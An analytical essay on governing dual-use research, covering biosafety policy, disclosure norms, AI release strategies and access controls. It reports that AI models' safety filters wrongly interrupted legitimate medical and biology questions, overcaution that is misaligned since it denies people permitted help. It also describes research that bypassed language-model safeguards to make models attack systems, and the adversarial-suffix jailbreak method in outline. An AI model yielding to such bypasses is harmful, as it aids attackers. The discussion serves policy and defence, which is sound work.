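Sharing the job of assessing papers can lead everyone to do less of it. Suppose a researcher, a committee and a journal each check for dangerous papers, and each independently misses 30% of them. Together they miss only 2.7%. If each is less careful because the others are also checking, and misses 70%, together they miss 34%, which is more than one careful checker would miss alone.

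*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* gives a hypothetical example. Dr Lin, a virologist, plans to make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, and tells the university's biosafety committee about the risks. The committee is short of time and has no training in dual-use research, but approves the study without consulting an expert. Lin takes the approval as a sign that the worry was exaggerated. A journal then publishes the methods without raising concerns, and months later they turn up in an online forum.

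Nobody here has a very good excuse, though Lin can blame the committee, the committee can say that the journal should have objected, and the journal can say that the university had approved the work. The committee is probably most to blame, because it had the job of assessing the study and didn't find anyone able to do it. Lin was open about the risks, which counts for a lot, but could have asked whether anyone with the right expertise had read the proposal. The journal could no longer prevent the research, but it could have declined to publish the methods.

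Sharing responsibility can therefore reduce how much a researcher has to check personally, but only as far as the researcher has good reason to think somebody else is checking well. Williams-Jones notes that the parties have different kinds of responsibility. Researchers influence which risks are foreseeable, funders influence what gets rewarded, and governments often regulate only after a technology has begun to circulate. Later regulation can't relieve a researcher of a decision that has to be made now. *Unmet Expectations*, which surveys life scientists, reports that international guidance already expects scientists to act where no rules exist yet.

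It helps to name one person in advance who has to make the final decision. Miller argues that people can be fully responsible for a joint outcome largely because their role already made them so. A named person also can't later say that the decision belonged to someone else. Naming one person prevents the unilateralist's curse too, as long as the others accept the decision. The named person may still make a mistake, so they should hear from people who disagree.

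The student and the well-known researcher may both have nobody to hand the decision to. But the well-known researcher has more reason to seek an outside assessment and can get one more easily, since experts are more likely to reply. A prominent person also has a better chance of creating a suitable body where none exists. Szilard had been proposing secrecy since 1935 without lasting success, while Breit got the journals to agree within weeks, helped by the war but also by his seat in the Academy.

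## Whether disclosure norms and laws ask more of those with greater reach

Breit's committee withheld papers on fission no matter who wrote them. Most of today's rules on dual-use research also apply regardless of the size of the author's audience. A duty may depend on the work's content, where the author submits it, or the size of the company behind it. European Union law is the main exception, because some of its duties depend on the number of users. But those duties fall on companies that provide AI models or online platforms, not on people who write papers.

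### Content: the life sciences

Under American life-science policy, a researcher's duties depend on what an experiment could produce and who pays for it. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger properties. The order also called for new restrictions within months, but in September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without any.

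The United States Government (2026) issued its policy on high-risk life sciences research on 20 July 2026. It replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy focuses on the potential consequences of the research.

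The policy lists seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could have significant negative consequences for society. The government may fund research that could *potentially* lead to such an outcome, but only after a new independent body reviews the proposal.

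Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report it can lose eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

The policy is much less strict about publication. If a journal asks, authors describe the precautions they took, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. ASPR adds that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Researchers must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, which might include who will read the results, but they don't have to do more if they have a larger audience.

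Rules triggered by federal funding cover research unevenly. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) pointed out that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, and that federal policy generally leaves out privately funded work. The new policy narrows this gap a little by requiring institutions that take federal money for life sciences to check all their research in the field and report privately funded work that meets either definition. The government only encourages other institutions to do the same.

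The policy also does not cover most purely computational research. Someone may use software to design a new virus without breaching the prohibition, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make the virus.

The new system also needs detailed guidance before it can work. The policy gives agencies 180 days to write it, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, gives 120 days, until mid-November 2026. According to the notice, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place.

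### A weakness that somebody can fix

In computer security, the main duty arises when a researcher finds a specific flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells whoever can repair the flaw and gives them time to act before publishing. The student and the well-known researcher would both have to warn the maintainers of any program their method had broken into. Posting the method itself triggers no such duty, because the method has no maintainer.

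This exempts most research on AI hacking agents. Only one of the 54 papers in *Recognition Without Mitigation* reported a new vulnerability, and its authors told the vendor. But in nine of the papers, researchers deliberately bypassed a language model's safeguards to make it attack something, and none reported telling the model's provider.

The reasons for coordinated disclosure seem to apply to those safeguards, because their owner may be able to strengthen them before the bypass becomes widely known. The researchers apparently, and understandably, saw the bypass as a step in the experiment rather than a finding, but a bypass that works on one popular model may be more useful to an attacker than the rest of the paper. Warning the provider would matter most when an author has a large audience, because many readers could start using the bypass the same day.

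### Submission to a conference

AI researchers had few rules until recently. After the GPT-2 dispute, Crootof (2019) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the field had no agreement on what researchers owe when they publish. Some had begun to improvise, including Connor Leahy, whom she calls a "curious hacker". He rebuilt the largest GPT-2 model while OpenAI was still withholding it and planned to release his copy, but decided against it to help establish responsible norms.

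Crootof proposed ten factors for researchers to weigh, including how many people a release might harm, how likely and how lasting the harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it. She also mentions DREAD, a computer security scoring system that covers potential damage, reliability of the attack, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery. Both approaches include the number of potential victims but not the number of people who read the author's work, although that number can affect how likely the harm is.

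In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. A year later it introduced a checklist that covers societal impact alongside reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. ICML, another leading conference, began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but authors who thought they had nothing particular to highlight could meet the requirement with a stock sentence that ICML provided.

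Security conferences have gone further. *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares what six of them ask for in 2026:

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Measures against harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | In some cases |
| IEEE S&P | Required | In some cases | In some cases | No |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No | Required | No | No |
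| ACM CCS | In some cases | In some cases | In some cases | In some cases |
| NDSS | In some cases | Required | In some cases | No |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No | No | No | No |

("In some cases" covers both conditional requirements and encouragement.) All six may reject papers that don't comply, even AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two on ethics. USENIX asks for the most. Its authors must identify who could be affected, weigh the harms, explain why they decided to go ahead, and either describe measures against each harm or list the risks that remain.

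A review rule that applies only when a paper is submitted affects people with small audiences most. A student may need a conference paper to get a job, while a well-known researcher can post the same method to two million people without submitting it anywhere. The person who could do more harm can therefore avoid the review more easily.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The most detailed attempt to set norms for the whole field is the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The Partnership is a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. Its white paper makes six recommendations:

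1. Researchers should report more in their papers: how much the work contributes and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power they used.
2. They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, when a team can still change its plans.
4. Leaders should commend researchers who identify harmful consequences.
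5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how well authors have engaged with the consequences.
6. They should set up a separate review, by experts from several fields, to decide what to do about risky papers.

The last two recommendations separate the quality of an author's discussion from the danger of the work. If a conference rejected papers for the risks their authors admitted, authors would learn to hide those risks. The separate reviewers could instead look for a safer way to publish, such as removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people.

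The white paper also includes the rule of thumb that the more a paper contributes, the more its authors should reflect on its consequences. They can cite somebody else's discussion if the paper makes a small improvement, but should write their own if it makes a breakthrough. The Partnership wanted to avoid hundreds of face recognition papers repeating the same worries about surveillance.

This is a sensible way to divide up the writing, but it leaves out reach. The student and the researcher posted the same method, so both have the same obligation under the rule. If the researcher only shares the student's link, the researcher has contributed nothing new and owes no reflection, despite bringing the method two million readers. The Partnership recognises part of the problem. It notes that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the separate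 review. It also worries that authors might understate their contribution to avoid the extra work.

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) come closer to asking more of influential people. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they recommend that senior academics lead by example. But this recommendation is based on seniority, so it also applies to professors with few followers.

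#### What became of them

The fifth recommendation has made the most progress, since several leading conferences now ask about consequences. NeurIPS follows the sixth by sending papers that reviewers flag to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Companies have made some progress on early review. Boulanin and colleagues found that those building the most advanced models routinely take technical and procedural measures against misuse, though inconsistently, and that some are more open than others about their methods. Universities have made less progress on the second recommendation, and the same report describes their efforts to teach responsible AI as limited. It is hard to tell from outside whether leaders commend people who point out risks.

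It is also hard to tell how much the white paper influenced any of this, because NeurIPS introduced its impact statement before the Partnership published the paper, and security researchers already had their own ethical guidelines.

### What researchers do

The audit of papers on hacking agents shows that practice in at least one risky field falls well short of the first recommendation, though most of the papers came out before the 2026 conference rules. Researchers acknowledged dual use in 57% of the papers but reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, 48% contained no countermeasure at all, not even general advice to defenders.

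The researchers were much better at protecting their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one precaution, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. They explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits, and explained why they went ahead, in only 7%. They noted in only two papers that better language models would make the agent more dangerous if misused, although anyone with the code can swap in a newer model.

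Researchers who published their code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than those who withheld them (70% against 44%). They also reported countermeasures more often (41% against 26%), if general advice counts as a countermeasure. One of the two auditors coded the papers, and they then reviewed every code on which two language models disagreed.

The auditors doubt that the new conference rules will change much, because an author can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. USENIX's rule is better, but it still allows an author to list a risk and leave it in place.

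#### Screening biology preprints

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. A search for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms reduced these to 2,361. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent and had a language model, GPT-4.1, score each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen infect new hosts. They repeated the scoring three times and flagged any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

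They flagged 232 preprints, or 23% of those scored. If the same proportion held for all 2,361, there would be about 550, or roughly 1% of the whole collection. This estimate is rough because the most recent preprints may not be typical and the keyword search will have missed some.

A flagged preprint isn't necessarily dangerous, either. The model read only titles and abstracts, which rarely contain the details needed to repeat an experiment, and the researchers did no large-scale check by human experts. For nine of the 17 criteria, the model's repeated scores didn't agree well enough even for exploratory work. A second model gave the keyword-selected preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the 23% probably depends heavily on the choice of model.

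The study is better evidence that work close to dual-use concerns routinely appears on open servers than of how much danger that work creates. Sharma and colleagues suggest modest changes, such as a box that authors tick to declare dual-use content, or open abstracts with detailed methods restricted to verified researchers. A tick box would be easy to add, but if authors expected a tick to delay their paper, it would have the weakness that the Partnership on AI warned about.

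#### What researchers say they want

The most recent evidence on attitudes comes from discussions that Boulanin and colleagues held with students, academics and companies between 2022 and 2025. Small and medium-sized firms commonly said that dual use was rarely a top priority and that they felt far less equipped to deal with it than the major AI companies. People who attend such discussions are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so actual concern may be even lower.

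In 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought institutions should review work for potential harms before publishing it. The Partnership on AI heard more varied opinions in its meetings around the same time. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do.

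Researchers can support review in general and still skip it for their own papers, especially if nobody provides it. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since. None of this research compares authors by audience size, so it can't show whether prominent researchers take more care than unknown ones.

### Laws triggered by size

Several American states now use size to decide which developers of the most advanced AI models to regulate. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Coverage under Illinois' SB 315 also depends on size.

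Size and reach often go together, but not always. A developer may earn billions from a few large customers, while a small team may build a free app that tens of millions of people use. Computing power roughly indicates what a model can do, and revenue what its developer can afford, but neither measures how many people have the model or who they are.

There is good reason to base duties on revenue, because a duty that costs $2 million a year to meet is trivial for a company that earns $10 billion but could close one that earns $3 million. For the same reason, under the expected-harm argument, an author has to take only precautions that are worth their cost. But a revenue test may exempt a small developer with a very dangerous model from the duties it most needs to meet.

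### Laws triggered by reach

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by reach. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

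A model can fall into this category in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, however many users it has. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include the number of registered end users and the model's effect on the market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

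A model that passes 10,000 business users is therefore presumed to meet only one criterion for systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria. Counting users also works best for hosted models, because their providers know who has an account. When a developer publishes weights, people can copy them from one another without registering, so the count may miss much of the audience for the kind of release that is hardest to recall.

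The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a simpler test. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess every year how its service might contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content or threats to public security, take reasonable steps against them, and pay for an independent audit. Smaller platforms have to deal with illegal content reported to them, but don't have to look for systemic risks in this way.

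Suppose the researcher posts the software method on X, which the European Commission designated as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act in 2023. X has to consider how its recommendation system might spread harmful material. The researcher has no extra duty under the Act, even though the method spreads because they have two million followers.

Under the 45-million-user threshold, a platform with 44.9 million users avoids duties that apply to one with 45 million, although the expected harm is almost the same. Regulators need a fixed threshold that they and the platforms can both check, even though a moral duty can grow gradually with the audience.

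### Why providers and not authors?

Under the AI Act, an individual who puts a model on the market can be its provider, just as a company can. But the Act doesn't cover models developed and used solely for scientific research, and writing a paper about a model doesn't make the author its provider.

The distinction rests partly on control. A company that hosts a model can still act against misuse after release, but an author mostly can't. A yearly risk assessment is therefore more useful to the company, which can act on the results.

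The size of an audience is also hard to predict. A platform can report its monthly users, but the student's post might reach 200 people or two million, depending on who shares it. A law that made every author with more than a million followers assess the risks of each post would cover footballers and film critics but miss a student whose 200 readers belong to a criminal forum. Lawmakers would have to narrow it to dangerous content, and the duty would then depend more on what a post contained than on its author's reach.

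These are good reasons not to copy the EU's thresholds into rules for authors, but they don't show that prominent authors owe no extra care. If anything, losing control of the work after publication is a reason to take more care beforehand, as it was for published weights. The law leaves that part of the decision to the author's conscience, an employer or a conference, and a researcher who posts to a personal account may have only conscience to go by.

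### Free speech and compulsory limits

Governments could go further and ban people from publishing certain results. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) examines the case against such bans before defending limited ones.

Opponents argue that science advances when researchers choose their own questions and share the answers, and that the resulting knowledge is valuable both in itself and for human health. The philosopher David Resnik adds that a power to censor can do harm even if nobody uses it, because researchers may avoid subjects that might be censored. For example, a researcher unsure whether the authorities would object to a study of software flaws may choose a safer topic, leaving the flaws unrepaired.

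Evans and colleagues reply that openness isn't always worth its risks. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious and deadly as smallpox, publishing the method could be catastrophic. They also doubt that scientists should have the final say. In 2005 an American advisory board unanimously supported publication of a paper on rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus. The editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. Six years later the same board recommended leaving key methods out of the two bird flu papers, then changed its mind after the authors revised them. In both cases the board could only advise.

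#### The trouble with a simple balance

Evans and colleagues reject letting a regulator ban publication whenever the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, partly because repressive governments routinely justify censorship by pointing to the dangers of what they suppress.

Honest regulators would also tend to block too much, because they get blamed for attacks but no credit for discoveries. If a paper has an expected benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 40, an agency that gives the benefit a quarter of its proper weight will compare 25 with 40 and ban the paper. Telling the agency to favour openness wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers still couldn't predict how much weight it would give openness in their own case.

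#### Borrowing from free-speech theory

Evans and colleagues therefore take three ideas from the theory and law of free speech. The first is the separation of powers. A body that decides on publication should be independent of short-term political pressure and of the agencies whose work it judges. The American advisory board lacked this independence. NIH coordinated it and also paid for much of the research in question, and in 2014 NIH dismissed the board's founding members just as concern about that research was growing.

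The second idea is strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to it, and restricts speech as little as possible. Regulators could use a similar test before forbidding publication, and a milder one for less intrusive steps such as withdrawing funding.

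The philosopher Thomas Scanlon asked when free and equal people could reasonably reject a limit on expression. They could accept a ban on instructions for making bombs from household materials, because it removes a means of violence without telling anybody what to think. But they could reject a ban on arguments for revolution, even if it prevented as much violence, because people are entitled to judge arguments for themselves. On this view, a government may restrict a recipe for a pandemic virus but not climate research it finds politically inconvenient.

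The software method is closer to the bomb instructions, at least in the parts of the program that only an intruder needs. A post warning that anyone with a chatbot can break into a hospital is closer to the political argument, because it makes a claim about the world that other people can test and dispute. The post may draw attackers' attention, and a prominent author may be wrong to write it, but the law should not restrict it.

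A legal limit that applied only to authors with large audiences would have difficulty passing these tests. If the program is dangerous enough to ban, letting the student post it would leave the danger in place, since any reader could repost it from a larger account. A government could also use such a limit against its best-known critics, who have large audiences.

#### Whether limits can work

Anyone can publish online without a journal, rivals in other countries may publish first, and private laboratories may escape review. Evans and colleagues accept that these problems count against censorship, but argue that how well a limit must work depends on the stakes. If a result could kill billions of people, even an imperfect barrier might be worth having. A method for finding software flaws is much less dangerous, so a ban that most determined authors could evade would be harder to defend.

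A temporary limit is easier to justify. After scientists discovered what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin with no known antidote, they agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. They published it in June 2015, once tests had shown that an existing antitoxin worked. A similar rule would make authors wait while maintainers repaired the flaws already found. It would apply to the student and the researcher alike, although waiting is harder on someone who has not yet made a name, as Szilard pointed out about physicists.

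## Ways to limit who gets a dangerous result

The scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence still announced that they had found the toxin. An author can also limit the reach of a dangerous result by publishing weaker versions first, leaving out the method, warning some people before others, or giving only vetted users access.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version of a system first and stronger ones later. Anyone can eventually get the full system, so the final audience may be just as large as with an immediate release. But the early versions are less useful to attackers, and the developer has time to learn more before releasing the full system, which can't be undone.

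The best-known case in AI is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

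Four outside research groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. The version released in May scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that it could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions, which was a reason for caution. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions.

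That last finding is only weak evidence that the system is safe. If each of 10,000 users has a one in a million chance of misusing a system, there is only a 1% chance that any of them will. If each user's chance is ten times higher, the total is still only about 10%. A trial with no observed misuse therefore barely distinguishes a fairly safe system from one that is ten times as dangerous. OpenAI was also watching public forums, and it acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe. A staged release is better for measuring what a system can do than for finding the rare person who will misuse it.

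Withholding GPT-2 also made it famous. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and on 14 February many of them reported that it had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The Next Web complained that the decision immediately became the story and that few outlets covered the research. Solaiman and colleagues found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and attributed this to the media attention. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to have little technical skill, so the publicity probably did little harm. Still, OpenAI had kept the strongest model from almost everyone while telling a large audience what a criminal might do with it, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

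Other people could also rebuild the model, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One of the replicators, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but thought it might set a useful precedent. It did influence Hugging Face and the Grover team, which both adopted similar approaches that year.

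A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

### Redaction

An author can redact a paper by publishing the finding without the details needed to repeat the work. The paper can have just as many readers, but fewer of them can use it. Ideally, people who need the details can get them privately.

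The two bird flu papers were the hardest test of redaction. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about his team's H5N1 work with ferrets. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it a "stupid" experiment and described the result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press reported the work before any journal had published the paper, so redacting the paper later could hide the method but not the fact that it worked.

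In December the American advisory board on biosecurity voted unanimously against publishing either Fouchier's paper or Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in full. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, the board thought the benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring birds did not justify the risk that somebody would build a weapon. It recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to replicate the experiments. Authorised researchers would get the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

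Opinion began to shift in February 2012, when 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva. At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts. It now voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to six for full publication of Fouchier's after some further clarifications (NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012)). NIH said the board had taken into account clearer information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information.

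The board dropped redaction partly because it had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed, and partly because it "couldn't make redaction work", as board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths*. There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to set one up. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

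Redaction therefore failed partly because nobody had built the private channel in advance. The case doesn't show whether redaction would have prevented any harm, because the board had decided that the danger was smaller than it had first feared.

Authors can try to hide how a program works by publishing only the version that computers run, without the source code that programmers can read. This kind of redaction protects less than it used to because, as Happe and colleagues point out, language models can now turn such programs back into source code.

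### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure delays the result for everyone except the people who can fix the flaw. After the maintainer has confirmed the flaw and prepared a fix, the maintainer and the finder agree on a date and publish the fix with a short description of the flaw. The full details often follow once most users have installed the fix.

Time limits stop software makers from delaying forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the fix comes in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days. Until then, users remain exposed to a flaw they don't know about, so some security researchers have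 long preferred full disclosure, which means publishing the details immediately to force the maker to act.

A deadline makes sense only if somebody can use the time to fix the weakness. Aaron Gokaslan, who replicated GPT-2 with Cohen, told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months seemed excessive compared with the month or so that is common for software flaws. But that limit suits software flaws because somebody can patch them, and there is no similar patch for convincing fake text.

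In 2003, a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a forbidden request could make several companies' chatbots answer it. They told the companies before publishing. A company can quickly block a particular string, but the weakness comes from how the model learned to respond to text, and an attacker can search for new strings. Retraining may make such strings harder to find without removing the weakness.

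When no full repair is possible, a fixed disclosure deadline mainly determines when attackers get the details. Telling users how to limit the damage is then more useful, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the model makes a payment. The author can publish that advice immediately and withhold the working attack strings.

### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a developer vets people and gives the capability only to those who pass. Fewer people get it, and the developer has some control over who they are.

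In February 2026, OpenAI started a pilot programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that let invited organisations use its model GPT-5.3-Codex for defence (The Week's *OpenAI plans rival to Anthropic's 'dangerous' new AI model 'Mythos'* (2026)). In April, Anthropic went further by giving Claude Mythos Preview to the firms in Project Glasswing and withholding it from the public. Mosk found that those firms then disclosed far more flaws.

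But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Happe and colleagues describe its capabilities as comparable. Trusted access gives defenders a head start only until a rival offers the same capability more widely, which in this case may have taken only weeks.

In biology, OpenAI began with narrow access and widened it. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to qualified business customers in the United States. Customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. In May OpenAI extended access to vetted developers and American government partners working on defence against biological threats (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).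 It opened access to organisations worldwide in June, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026), and announced sponsored access for academic laboratories in October.

This approach combines trusted access with staged release, but the audience grows in stages rather than the model. OpenAI kept the vetting as the audience grew. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still lists trust-based access among the safeguards.

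In September 2026, OpenAI announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on safeguards to detect dangerous requests. It warned that these safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse, and slow or stop it (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anthropic, facing complaints about the same problem, said its newest models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, which suggests that it had come to regard most of the earlier interruptions as unnecessary.

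Some mistakes are unavoidable because dangerous applicants are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them intend harm. The vetting catches nine of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants. One attacker gets in instead of ten, but about 500 honest people are left out, and they make up 98% of everyone rejected. That could be a good trade for a tool that helps someone make a pandemic virus, but it would be a poor one for a tool that helps guess weak passwords.

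### Restricting data

In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments and scientists restrict access to a narrow band of data on pathogens and leave other biological data open. A table showing how particular mutations change the way a virus spreads may mean little to most readers, but developers can train a biological AI model on it and then publish the model. Restricting the data would therefore limit how many AI systems are trained on the result, as well as how many people see it.

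The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, chose to leave viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers then recovered some of the missing ability by training the published model further on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They could do this because those genomes were still public. This is an argument for restricting the most dangerous data at the source, where one decision covers every developer.

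Restricting data can delay scientists who track outbreaks or design vaccines, because they need some of the same data, often quickly. It also can't recall data that people have already copied, so it would work best for unpublished measurements. The delays might be tolerable if researchers had to pass only one check. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting people once and then giving them access to several AI models on the same terms, and they point to genomics as a field where related arrangements already exist. The proposal in *Science* needs the kind of trusted channel that the H5N1 board couldn't find.

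### Proof without the method

Authors can sometimes prove that a result is real without showing how they got it. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. The standard illustration involves a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a friend who is colour-blind. You want to convince the friend that the balls differ without saying which is which. The friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

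(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

After 20 correct answers the friend can be almost certain that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

In 2026 Google researchers used this kind of proof after finding a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other digital currencies. They published a proof that they had quantum circuits of the size they claimed, but withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the attack. People who run these currencies could then judge how urgently to change their cryptography, without attackers getting the instructions.

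The circumstances were unusually favourable. Nobody yet has a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack, so defenders have time to prepare. They can do so without seeing the circuits because replacement cryptography already exists. The claim was also exact enough to prove mathematically. The same is true, at least in principle, of "this input makes this version of the program crash", but "this method can break into most hospitals" is too vague to prove.

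Even if a proof hides the method, capable rivals learn from it that a better attack exists, which may be the most useful hint they could get. Other scientists can confirm the result but can't learn from the idea behind it.

An easier technique is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later gets the file can check that it produces the same code. The hash lets an author prove when they had a result and claim credit for it after the repairs are finished, but it doesn't prove that the result works.

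### Who loses access, and who decides

All these methods make it harder for outsiders to check what researchers and companies claim. Nobody can repeat an experiment from a paper that leaves out the method, and critics can't test a model they can't use. Selected outsiders can still do some of this work, as the groups at Cornell and Middlebury did with GPT-2. But a tester who depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers don't have to fear losing it.

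Restrictions also favour large organisations. Crootof warned in 2019 that closed publication systematically helps bigger research institutions at the expense of smaller ones. OpenAI found that each agreement to share GPT-2 took detailed negotiation, which is easier for an organisation with lawyers. OpenAI gave American companies access to GPT-Rosalind in April, but its plan for academic laboratories came six months later. The delay may have been reasonable, because a company with a compliance department is easier to vet than a small laboratory. But an organisation's size is a poor guide to how much good it can do. For example, the volunteers who maintain a program on billions of devices may need a tool for finding flaws more than a large bank does.

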